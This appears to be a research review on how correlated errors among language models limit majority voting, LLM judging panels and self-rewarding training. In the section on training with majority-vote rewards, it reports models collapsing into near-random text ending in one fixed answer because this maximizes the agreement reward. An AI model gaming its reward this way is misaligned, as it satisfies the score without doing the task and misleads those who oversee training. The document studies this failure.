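Goel and colleagues used a more realistic test, in which nine models judged whether free-text answers to exam questions were right, without an answer key. The largest of the three Qwen2.5 judges approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though on multiple-choice questions the smaller Qwen model was 41% accurate and Llama 51%. Across all the judges, approval rose with the similarity between the judge and the model being judged, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make its approval independent.

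The same overlap could affect people who apply for several jobs. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest for the same job description. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, since all the firms would invite the same people. Rejection by every firm isn't necessarily an error, though, because some applicants may have been unsuitable.

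Diversity also had drawbacks. When each firm could hire only one person, firms did best with the latest models, which were more accurate than randomly selected ones but also more alike. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had many offers to choose from. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that someone will be shut out entirely. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), Gorecki and Hardt found in 2025 that systematic exclusion with no recourse is rare.

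### Similar answers where nothing is right or wrong

Models also resemble one another when a request has no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 responses per request from each. They used another model to represent each response's meaning as a list of numbers, then compared these lists on a scale where 1 means the same. Different models' responses to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on machine-written text as possible causes, but tested neither.

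Responses to unrelated requests are a weak comparison, because two responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected responses from people, so we can't tell whether the models are unusually alike.

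Newer models partly reproduce the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors about time fell into two main groups, rivers and weaving. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. The other comparisons were scattered, and weaving appeared in 13.6% of responses. Time also produced some of the least varied metaphors of the 12 topics they tested.

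The shared metaphors show that models from competing companies can settle on the same answer when no fact favours it. This agreement doesn't measure shared error, because a metaphor can't be false. If a user asked several agents which of four slogans was best, a unanimous choice might reflect only the tendency that leads them to compare time to a river.

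## Experiments that ask one model many times

Taking a majority vote over many runs of one model removes occasional slips, such as a dropped minus sign, but not an error the model makes in most runs. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. The majority is right 35% of the time with three runs and 2% of the time with 101, while the winning answer's share of the votes approaches 60% as runs are added. That share measures how often the model gives the answer, which need not match the probability that the answer is right.

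Now suppose the model is still right in 40% of runs, but its errors are split evenly among six wrong answers. In 101 runs, the right answer gets about 40 votes and each wrong one about 10, so the right answer nearly always wins.

### Self-consistency, then and now

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They built on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers usually had the model choose the most probable word at each step, which yields a single answer. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 answers and chose the most common one. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

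On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting the votes by the probability the model assigned to each solution did not improve accuracy further (74.1%), because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all of its solutions, right or wrong.

Those models made many slips that a vote could correct. With newer models, *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains level off after a few samples and sometimes shrink with many samples. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions and found that voting over 64 samples was less accurate than using one sample on most questions.

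Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. Suppose a model is right in 10% of runs on three questions and in 60% of runs on two others, and its wrong runs on a question all give the same answer. With enough runs, voting takes accuracy to 0% on the first three questions and 100% on the other two. Accuracy falls on three of the five questions, but the average rises from 30% to 40%. It would be better to vote only on the questions where voting helps, but *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its next word could identify them.

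*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning, in 74,944 samples. Reasoning concentrated the errors on fewer wrong answers, which makes a vote less useful. But it also made errors rarer, so the set of problems on which this matters shrank by a factor of 2.7. The evidence that concentration makes voting worse overall was inconclusive. The paper also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

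### An audit of agreement as a confidence score

A vote can improve accuracy even if the size of the majority is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding tested whether larger majorities were more often right, using 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

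For each combination of model, prompt and benchmark, Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority was right. If agreement were uninformative, the correlation would be 0. The twelve correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. These are weak, though slightly less so than they look, because the correlation could not exceed 0.87 if half the majorities were right and no two questions had the same level of agreement. Correlations were mostly higher in mathematics (0.31 to 0.59) than in science (0.20 to 0.38). This fits the theory, since wrong answers can spread more widely among a thousand numbers than among four options, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

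The largest model agreed with itself the most and gained the least from doing so. The table shows the science results. The likelihood ratio, calculated from the other columns, compares how often the model reached 80% agreement when its majority answer was right with how often it did when that answer was wrong.

| Model | Majority right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those questions | Likelihood ratio of 80% agreement |
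|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 28% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on about 83% of the questions its majority got right, but also on about 71% of those it got wrong. Its majority was therefore wrong on 48% of the questions with high agreement, compared with 52% of all questions. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though participants wrote their own prompts. Some of these questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

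Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of the majority answer by 6.6 percentage points in science and 8 in mathematics. It had less effect on how well agreement predicted correctness. The correlation between the two rose from 0.26 to 0.38 in science, a borderline increase given the size of the study, and hardly changed in mathematics.

Some agreement came from the order of the options. Ding asked two of the models 48 science questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, again with 50 samples each. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. Shuffling also cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%. Avoiding D doesn't obviously explain this drop, because each letter was correct equally often in the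 original order. With so few questions, part of the drop may be chance.

An exploratory check found a similar pattern in three of Anthropic's Claude models, each sampled ten times on 48 science questions. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 15 questions. They chose the same wrong option on ten of these, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain answer letters would predict, so polling a second company's model would not have exposed those errors.

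The audit has several weaknesses. The participants may have shared code, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the test on one known version from April 2025. GPT-4.1 and mini were equally accurate (48%), but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of questions and mini on 63%. The main study also left out models trained to reason at length, so its 48% error rate may not apply to current systems. The audit still shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

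### Agreement as a training reward

Developers can also train a model to be consistent. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The scores usually depend on known correct answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the model's own votes instead:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. The program treats the most frequent answer as correct.
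3. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. The program adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more probable, then repeats the process with the adjusted model.

In early results, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems. It also rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on the broader MATH-500 set, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA.

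To see how the reward can raise agreement without raising accuracy, take two questions that each have one right and one tempting wrong answer. The model gives the right answer to question A in 60% of runs and to question B in 40%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if a round of training ran to completion, the majority answer's probability would go from *p* to

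$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and takes no account of whether that answer is right. Real training moves only part of the way in each step. Suppose that each round doubles the odds and that the vote keeps picking the same answer.

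| Rounds of training | Agreement on each question | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 14% | 50% |
| 4 | 96% | 96% | 4% | 50% |

The average reward equals the level of agreement, so it rises steadily while average accuracy stays the same. If questions like A outnumbered questions like B by seven to three, average accuracy would rise from 54% towards 70%, but a vote among many runs of the untrained model would already have achieved 70%. In this example, training lets a single run do as well as the vote did, and makes the model's wrong answers more consistent.

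He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if that answer never changes and each step makes it more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the model's most likely answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong vote can still produce mostly right rewards. Early in training on AIME, the vote was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong majority answer, so they correctly received a reward of zero. But the 92% figure overstates how well the method works, because most rewards can be right while training reinforces only a wrong answer. For example, if a wrong answer wins with 16% of the runs, the right answer gets 5%, and the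 rest are scattered among other wrong answers, 79% of the rewards are right.

### Lock-in and collapse

When two answers are almost equally probable, chance can decide which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, count a question as locked in once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In their simulation of a question with two close leaders, the answer that started second won 30% of the time, and the leading answer usually stopped changing long before lock-in. When they continued training real models for 300 steps, the leading answer did not change on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

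Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while the models newly learned to solve only 0.7%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, lost accuracy on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems even as its average rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them, lost accuracy on only 0.8%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that training raised accuracy on some problems and lowered it on others, and attributed the losses to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers.

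Longer training can ruin a model more generally. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards from votes with rewards from true answers on three sets of mathematics problems. The two worked about equally well at first. On the hardest set, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. A model that always gives the same answer earns the highest possible reward because its votes all agree.

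He and colleagues varied the training settings and found that nearly all of them ended in decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems mattered more than these settings. Training on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. On a small set, the model's answers to each problem soon agree, which leaves little to reward. Those answers may be wrong, but the model can settle on them without losing its general ability.

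### Why wrong votes sometimes do little harm

In a stranger case, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them. Training entrenched those wrong answers, yet the model's accuracy on other mathematics tests improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines the adjustments from a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Adjustments from wrong votes largely cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions, while adjustments from right answers add up because they have more in common.

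Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true answer labels and measuring the direction of the resulting adjustment. On their scale, 1 means the same direction as with true labels and −1 means the opposite. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the score at about 1. The score fell to 0.29 when they flipped a similar share by a common rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. Flipping 31% by that rule lowered it to −0.13. Majority votes scored about 1 on all five models, so the errors in those votes seem to have been mostly specific to each problem.

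This can explain how training sometimes beats the original model's vote, which cannot happen in the example with questions A and B. On 66 hard problems that the model had not trained on, its majority answer was initially wrong. After 20 training steps, the majority was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. Training on votes raised majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

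The training runs were short and used one Qwen model, and models from that family can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues also expect the cancellation to fail when the same misconception affects many problems, or when the model is trained on the same problems repeatedly until errors build up.

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop a model from rewarding its own drift. Shafayat and colleagues collected votes once, from the original model, and used them throughout training. Training became more stable and reached similar accuracy, but Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels worked less well than fresh votes for training their own model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) draws the reward from another version of the question or from a model other than the one in training. Outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof,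 are more promising according to He and colleagues, because they stay equally strict however consistent the model becomes.

### Where agreement within one model is useful

Agreement can help choose training problems. From their hardest problem set, Shafayat and colleagues kept the third on which the original model's answers agreed most. Training on these problems did not collapse in three passes, and the model reached about the same accuracy as it did when trained on the full set with true answers. A small set of problems with known answers is still useful, because it shows when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

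Agreement is also a good guide to how many samples to draw. In a simulation with the audit's data, Ding stopped sampling answers to a question once a consensus had formed. This took an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong exactly as often. Stopping early loses no accuracy if more samples wouldn't change the consensus, even when that consensus is wrong.

Low agreement can direct a human checker to likely errors. When GPT-4.1 mini used chain of thought, it fell short of 80% agreement on 41% of science questions. By the audit's figures, checking those questions would catch about 61% of its errors. GPT-4.1 fell below that level on 23% of questions, and checking them would catch only about 29% of its errors, not much more than the 23% expected from checking the same number at random. A developer therefore needs to test, for each model, how well low agreement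 predicts errors on questions with known answers.

Sending the uncertain questions to a larger model is riskier. Ding simulated a system that passed a question on whenever a cheaper model gave inconsistent answers to it. At best, the system answered 36% of the science questions correctly, compared with 34% when questions were passed on at random. Using GPT-4.1 mini for every question scored 40%, because the larger model at the end of the chain was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini.

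## Experiments that poll panels of different models

Repeated sampling cannot correct a mistake that a model makes on nearly every run, but a different model may not make that mistake. Two papers from 2026 measured how much polling different models helps. Their conclusions conflict, but their measurements agree much more closely. In one, a panel of nine different models was worth about two independent votes and did no better than its best model. In the other, a few different models corrected many errors that repeated sampling left uncorrected.

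### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs came from two collections, MNLI and SNLI. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models also chose the more plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI) and the better of two responses (RewardBench). Each of the four tests had 1,000 items.

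On MNLI, the judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, nine such judges are worth 2.18 independent ones. Five of them are already worth 1.96 on average.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
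| Best single judge right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Nine independent judges right (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The simulated judges had the same error rates as the real ones but voted independently. To account for difficulty, Kohli set those error rates separately for items on which people agreed strongly, moderately or weakly. This adjustment explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI. Difficulty could explain more, though, because disagreement among people may be a poor measure of what models find hard.

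All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges who all agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, because it occurred on 40% of the items the majority got right and 10% of those it got wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. In Ding's audit of repeated sampling, 80% agreement within one model had a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.9 on science questions, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

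Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. *Response drift across frontier large language models* found Claude and Gemini much less alike on other tasks, so the similarity between two models seems to depend heavily on the task. Extra votes can also lower accuracy. Removing Gemini raised the MNLI panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and in *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), three models chosen for their different behaviour beat a vote of all 25 at forecasting.

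Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sets with human labels. This comparison favours people because the same hundred annotators supplied both the human votes and the answer key.

### Whether weighting the votes helps

Kohli tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting some judges more than others. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated panel of independent judges.

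One of these tests weighted each judge by its accuracy, which could hardly have changed the result on MNLI, where accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. With weights so similar, any five judges outweigh the other four, as in a majority vote. Another method estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes alone. It produced the 11% on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. A third method, which sets the weights to offset correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

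Kohli's data don't fully support the paper's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. On SNLI, giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap, so the votes contained useful information that these methods did not use.

### Different models against repeated samples

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu compared two ways of choosing among 12 solutions that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote for each problem. The first, self-consistency, picked the most frequent answer among the 12. For the second, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing Qwen's solutions, and Liu picked the Qwen answer that most of these three models shared. Both methods chose from the same 12 candidates, so better candidates cannot explain a difference in accuracy between them.

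| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency right | Panel's choice right | At least one candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

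OlympiadBench is another set of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. On AIME 2024, the panel found a correct answer whenever Qwen had produced one. When all four models simply answered and voted, they were right on 70.0% of those problems, while 32 samples from Qwen alone reached 43.3%. A panel that included Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models then available, gave nearly the same results as the original panel.

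Liu also compared the panel with four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions. On MATH-500 the panel was right 96.6% of the time and the best verifier 95.6%, and on GPQA the figures were 35.9% and 32.3%. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. On five of the seven benchmarks, asking Qwen to score its own 12 solutions was less accurate than counting the votes among them.

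The panel's answers can also serve as a training reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 4.5 points on MATH-500 after training on solutions that matched the consensus of three other models. It gained 1.5 points from its own majority answers and 5.5 from the true answers. For a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the other models' consensus was no better than its own majority answers (gains of 8.5 and 9.0 points). Liu ran each version once, so small differences are weak evidence.

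### A formula for the shared-error floor

Liu derives a formula for how often a panel will be unanimous and wrong. It needs three measurements:

- *a*, the models' average accuracy
- *r*, the average error correlation between two models
- *s*, the shared-misconception rate, which is the share of wrong answers that fall on one common wrong answer

The model behind the formula assumes that each question has its own probability *p* of a right answer, the same for every agent. This probability varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters *ac* and (1 − *a*)*c*, where *c* = 1/*r* − 1. That choice gives *p* an average of *a* and makes the errors of any two agents correlate at *r*. Given *p*, the agents err independently, and each error has probability *s* of landing on the common wrong answer. For a panel of *n* agents, the shared-error floor is then

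$$\text{floor} = s^n \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{(1-a)c + j}{c + j}$$

The product is the probability that all *n* agents are wrong, and $s^n$ is the probability that all their errors are the common wrong answer. The table gives the formula's values for four agents that are each 80% accurate.

| Error correlation | All four wrong | Same wrong answer, if *s* = 0.5 | Same wrong answer, if *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
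| 0 | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 0.44% | 4.6% |

Correlated errors therefore produce much less false agreement when the wrong answers differ. At a correlation of 0.5, all four agents are wrong on 7% of questions, but if the common wrong answer makes up only half of all wrong answers, all four give it on fewer than 1 in 200 questions.

The same model predicts how often the most popular answer will be right. Its predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, but by much more on the hardest problems, where voting matters most. On AIME 2025, it predicted 53.1% accuracy, but the vote achieved 43.3%. One possible reason for the overestimate is that the formula counts every tie as a win for the right answer. If one of four AI models is right and the other three give three different wrong answers, the formula counts that four-way tie as a success.

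A user also needs questions with known answers to measure *a*, *r* and *s*. Some of these measurements may carry over between subjects. When Liu used the pattern of wrong answers from six benchmarks to make predictions for the seventh, the predictions were about as accurate as before.

The measured floor was zero on the 60 AIME problems, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. For MMLU-Pro, Liu had to extend the formula to allow several popular wrong answers, because the version with only one predicted 41%. The ten-option format alone cannot explain the high floor. Liu argues that it leads models to choose the same wrong answer, but four models picking at random among nine wrong options would all match only once in 729 times.

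Faulty marking may partly explain this. The four-model vote scored only 36.9% on GPQA, while GPT-4.1 mini alone reached 52% in Ding's audit. One of the shared GPQA errors that Liu examined was a chemical name without its full stereochemistry, which suggests that the models wrote out their answers rather than choosing from a list. Two of the six unanimous "errors" on GPQA were correct answers that strict matching had rejected. Liu reports no similar check for MMLU-Pro, so the 14.3% figure may be too high.

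### What reconciles the two papers

The errors of Liu's models are slightly more correlated than those on MNLI, so greater independence does not explain the models' success. By the same formula, four of these models are equivalent to fewer than two independent votes.

| | Kohli: MNLI | Liu: AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Error correlation | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.46 | not given |
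| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | not given |
| Most popular answer right | 72.0% | 70.0% | 95.6% | 36.9% | 45.8% |
| Questions with a unanimous answer | 31.9% | 33.3% | 85.0% | 13.1% | 48.0% |
| Unanimous answer right | 90.9% | 100% | 99.5% | 76.9% | 70.2% |
| Shared-error floor | 2.9% | 0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 14.3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper compares the panel with. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that a "wise" crowd can mean one that beats its average member or one that beats its best members. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points but only matched the best judge. Liu's main comparison is with repeated samples of Qwen, which was not the strongest model available. On AIME 2024, 12 samples of DeepSeek were right 63.3% of the time, so switching from Qwen to DeepSeek would have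 provided most of the panel's improvement over Qwen, from 36.7% to 70.0%. In Liu's programming test, as in Kohli's experiment, the panel did not beat its best member. The four-model vote solved 90.9% of the tasks, while the best member alone solved 93.3%.

Diversity itself did improve accuracy in some tests. When DeepSeek wrote the 12 candidate solutions for AIME 2024, the other models' votes raised accuracy from 63.3% to 83.3%. Liu also compared four different models with four runs of a single model, averaging the single-model results over the four models so that differences in strength could not explain the result. The mixed panel was 12.5 points more accurate on AIME 2024. In similar comparisons with two to four agents on AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

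A user may also not know in advance which model is best, and in that case a panel that matches its best member is useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it was right 68.3% of the time, less often than the panel.

The number of possible answers also affects how often errors match. An AIME answer can be any whole number up to 999, while an MNLI item has only two wrong labels. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of these they chose the same wrong label. But open answers don't guarantee that errors will differ. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) sampled models 200 times on each of 128 problems from AIME and 128 from MATH, another competition set with open answers. Where a wrong answer won the vote, it made up 20–63% of the wrong responses on AIME and 65–87% on MATH.

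The figures give little support to the explanation that solving a problem leads to more independent errors than judging someone else's answer, though it is plausible because a persuasive mistake can mislead every judge who reads it. Errors were about as strongly correlated among Liu's solvers (0.41 to 0.56, depending on the benchmark) as among Kohli's judges on RewardBench (0.44). Labelling sentence pairs is also closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to marking another agent's work. Neither paper ran the fairer test of comparing how strongly the same models' errors are correlated when they solve problems and when they judge answers to those problems.

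Some of the errors on MNLI are differences of opinion. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and on the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Contested labels make the panel's unanimous errors look worse than they are, but they don't explain the low effective number of votes, which was still only 2.67 on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

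Liu's largest gain also comes from very few problems. On AIME 2024, the panel's choice was right on 17 of 30 problems and self-consistency on 11. The panel chose the right answer whenever it was among the candidates, so it won on six problems and lost on none. If each of those six had been a coin toss, the panel would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning them all. Its lead shrinks on larger sets, to 7.2 points on OlympiadBench, 2.4 on MMLU-Pro and 1.4 on MATH-500. The 76.9% accuracy of unanimous answers on GPQA also comes from only 26 questions, and it rises to 85% if we count two correct answers that were marked wrong.

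### Predicting other models' answers

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that polling models does not make their answers more truthful. They asked five openly available models yes-or-no questions about common sense, general facts, expert subjects and events after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question. The researchers tried majority voting and four other rules, one of which gave more weight to confident answers. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

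Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, each agent votes and predicts how the others will vote, and the answer that gets more votes than predicted wins. If the agents expect 20% of the votes to be "yes" and 40% are, "yes" wins even though "no" has the majority. This can work when a minority knows the right answer and knows that most others will get it wrong, but the models seldom included such a minority. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time. On the other question sets, the opposite was about as accurate as chance.

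These predictions also showed that, when models are uncertain, they are better at predicting what other models will say than at identifying what is true. Similarity between models can produce this result alone, without any special insight into other models. Suppose that every model is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and that any two models give the same answer on 80%. A model that predicts that another model will give the same answer it did will be right 80% of the time, even though its own answers are correct only 60% of the time.

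To test whether models agree when no answer is correct, the researchers generated 10,000 random strings and asked models to choose A, B, C or D after each. Some pairs of models matched more often than their general preferences for particular letters would predict. The highest score was about 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so the models must share other tendencies. The experiment doesn't show how much those tendencies contribute to errors on real questions.

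The case against polling is weaker than Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest. They call yes-or-no questions the most favourable setting for polling, but such questions have only one wrong answer, so all the models that err give the same answer. In Liu's formula, this makes *s* = 1, the worst possible value. They also describe the forecasting questions as the clearest negative test, because every voting rule did about as well as chance. But if the individual models were no better than chance, voting would have failed even with independent errors. Finally, they attribute voting's success in mathematics to a separate check that can filter out wrong answers. Liu's panel had no such check, and its unanimous answers on MATH-500 were right 99.5% of the time.

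*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a later version of the same study, is more moderate. It argues that agreement does not prove an answer but may help flag questions that need checking. Kohli's results support this use. On MNLI, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where the vote was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest.

### How many approvals to require

Judges can approve something bad or reject something good, and one mistake may be much worse than the other. A company that reviews code before release might prefer delaying good code to releasing bad code, so it could require four approvals out of five instead of a simple majority. Li and Hai studied how correlated errors affect the best number of approvals to require.

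In this experiment, 28 models did four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking worked arithmetic for a planted error, reviewing programs for a planted bug, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, once with randomness turned off and three times with it on, for a total of 174,384 votes.

Three votes from the same model were almost copies, with a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority barely reduced the loss from mistakes. For openly available models from different families, the latent correlation averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. At 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured. Li and Hai also found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families.

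The repeated votes may have been so similar because the models had to reply with one word. When five models reasoned before checking claims, the latent correlation between votes from the same model fell from 1.00 to 0.80. Reasoning also seemed to reduce the correlation between different models among eleven openly available ones, but there was no clear reduction among eight leading commercial models. On MNLI, however, Kohli found that written reasoning raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. These results don't settle whether reasoning makes the errors of different models more alike.

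Li and Hai measure the cost of a voting rule by its loss:

$$\text{loss} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad})$$

The weight κ is the number of bad items per good item, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a bad item than to reject a good one. Suppose each of five judges approves 80% of good items and 25% of bad ones, and κ is 4.

| Approvals required | Loss if judges are independent | Loss if latent correlation is 0.6 |
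|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.47 | 1.01 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

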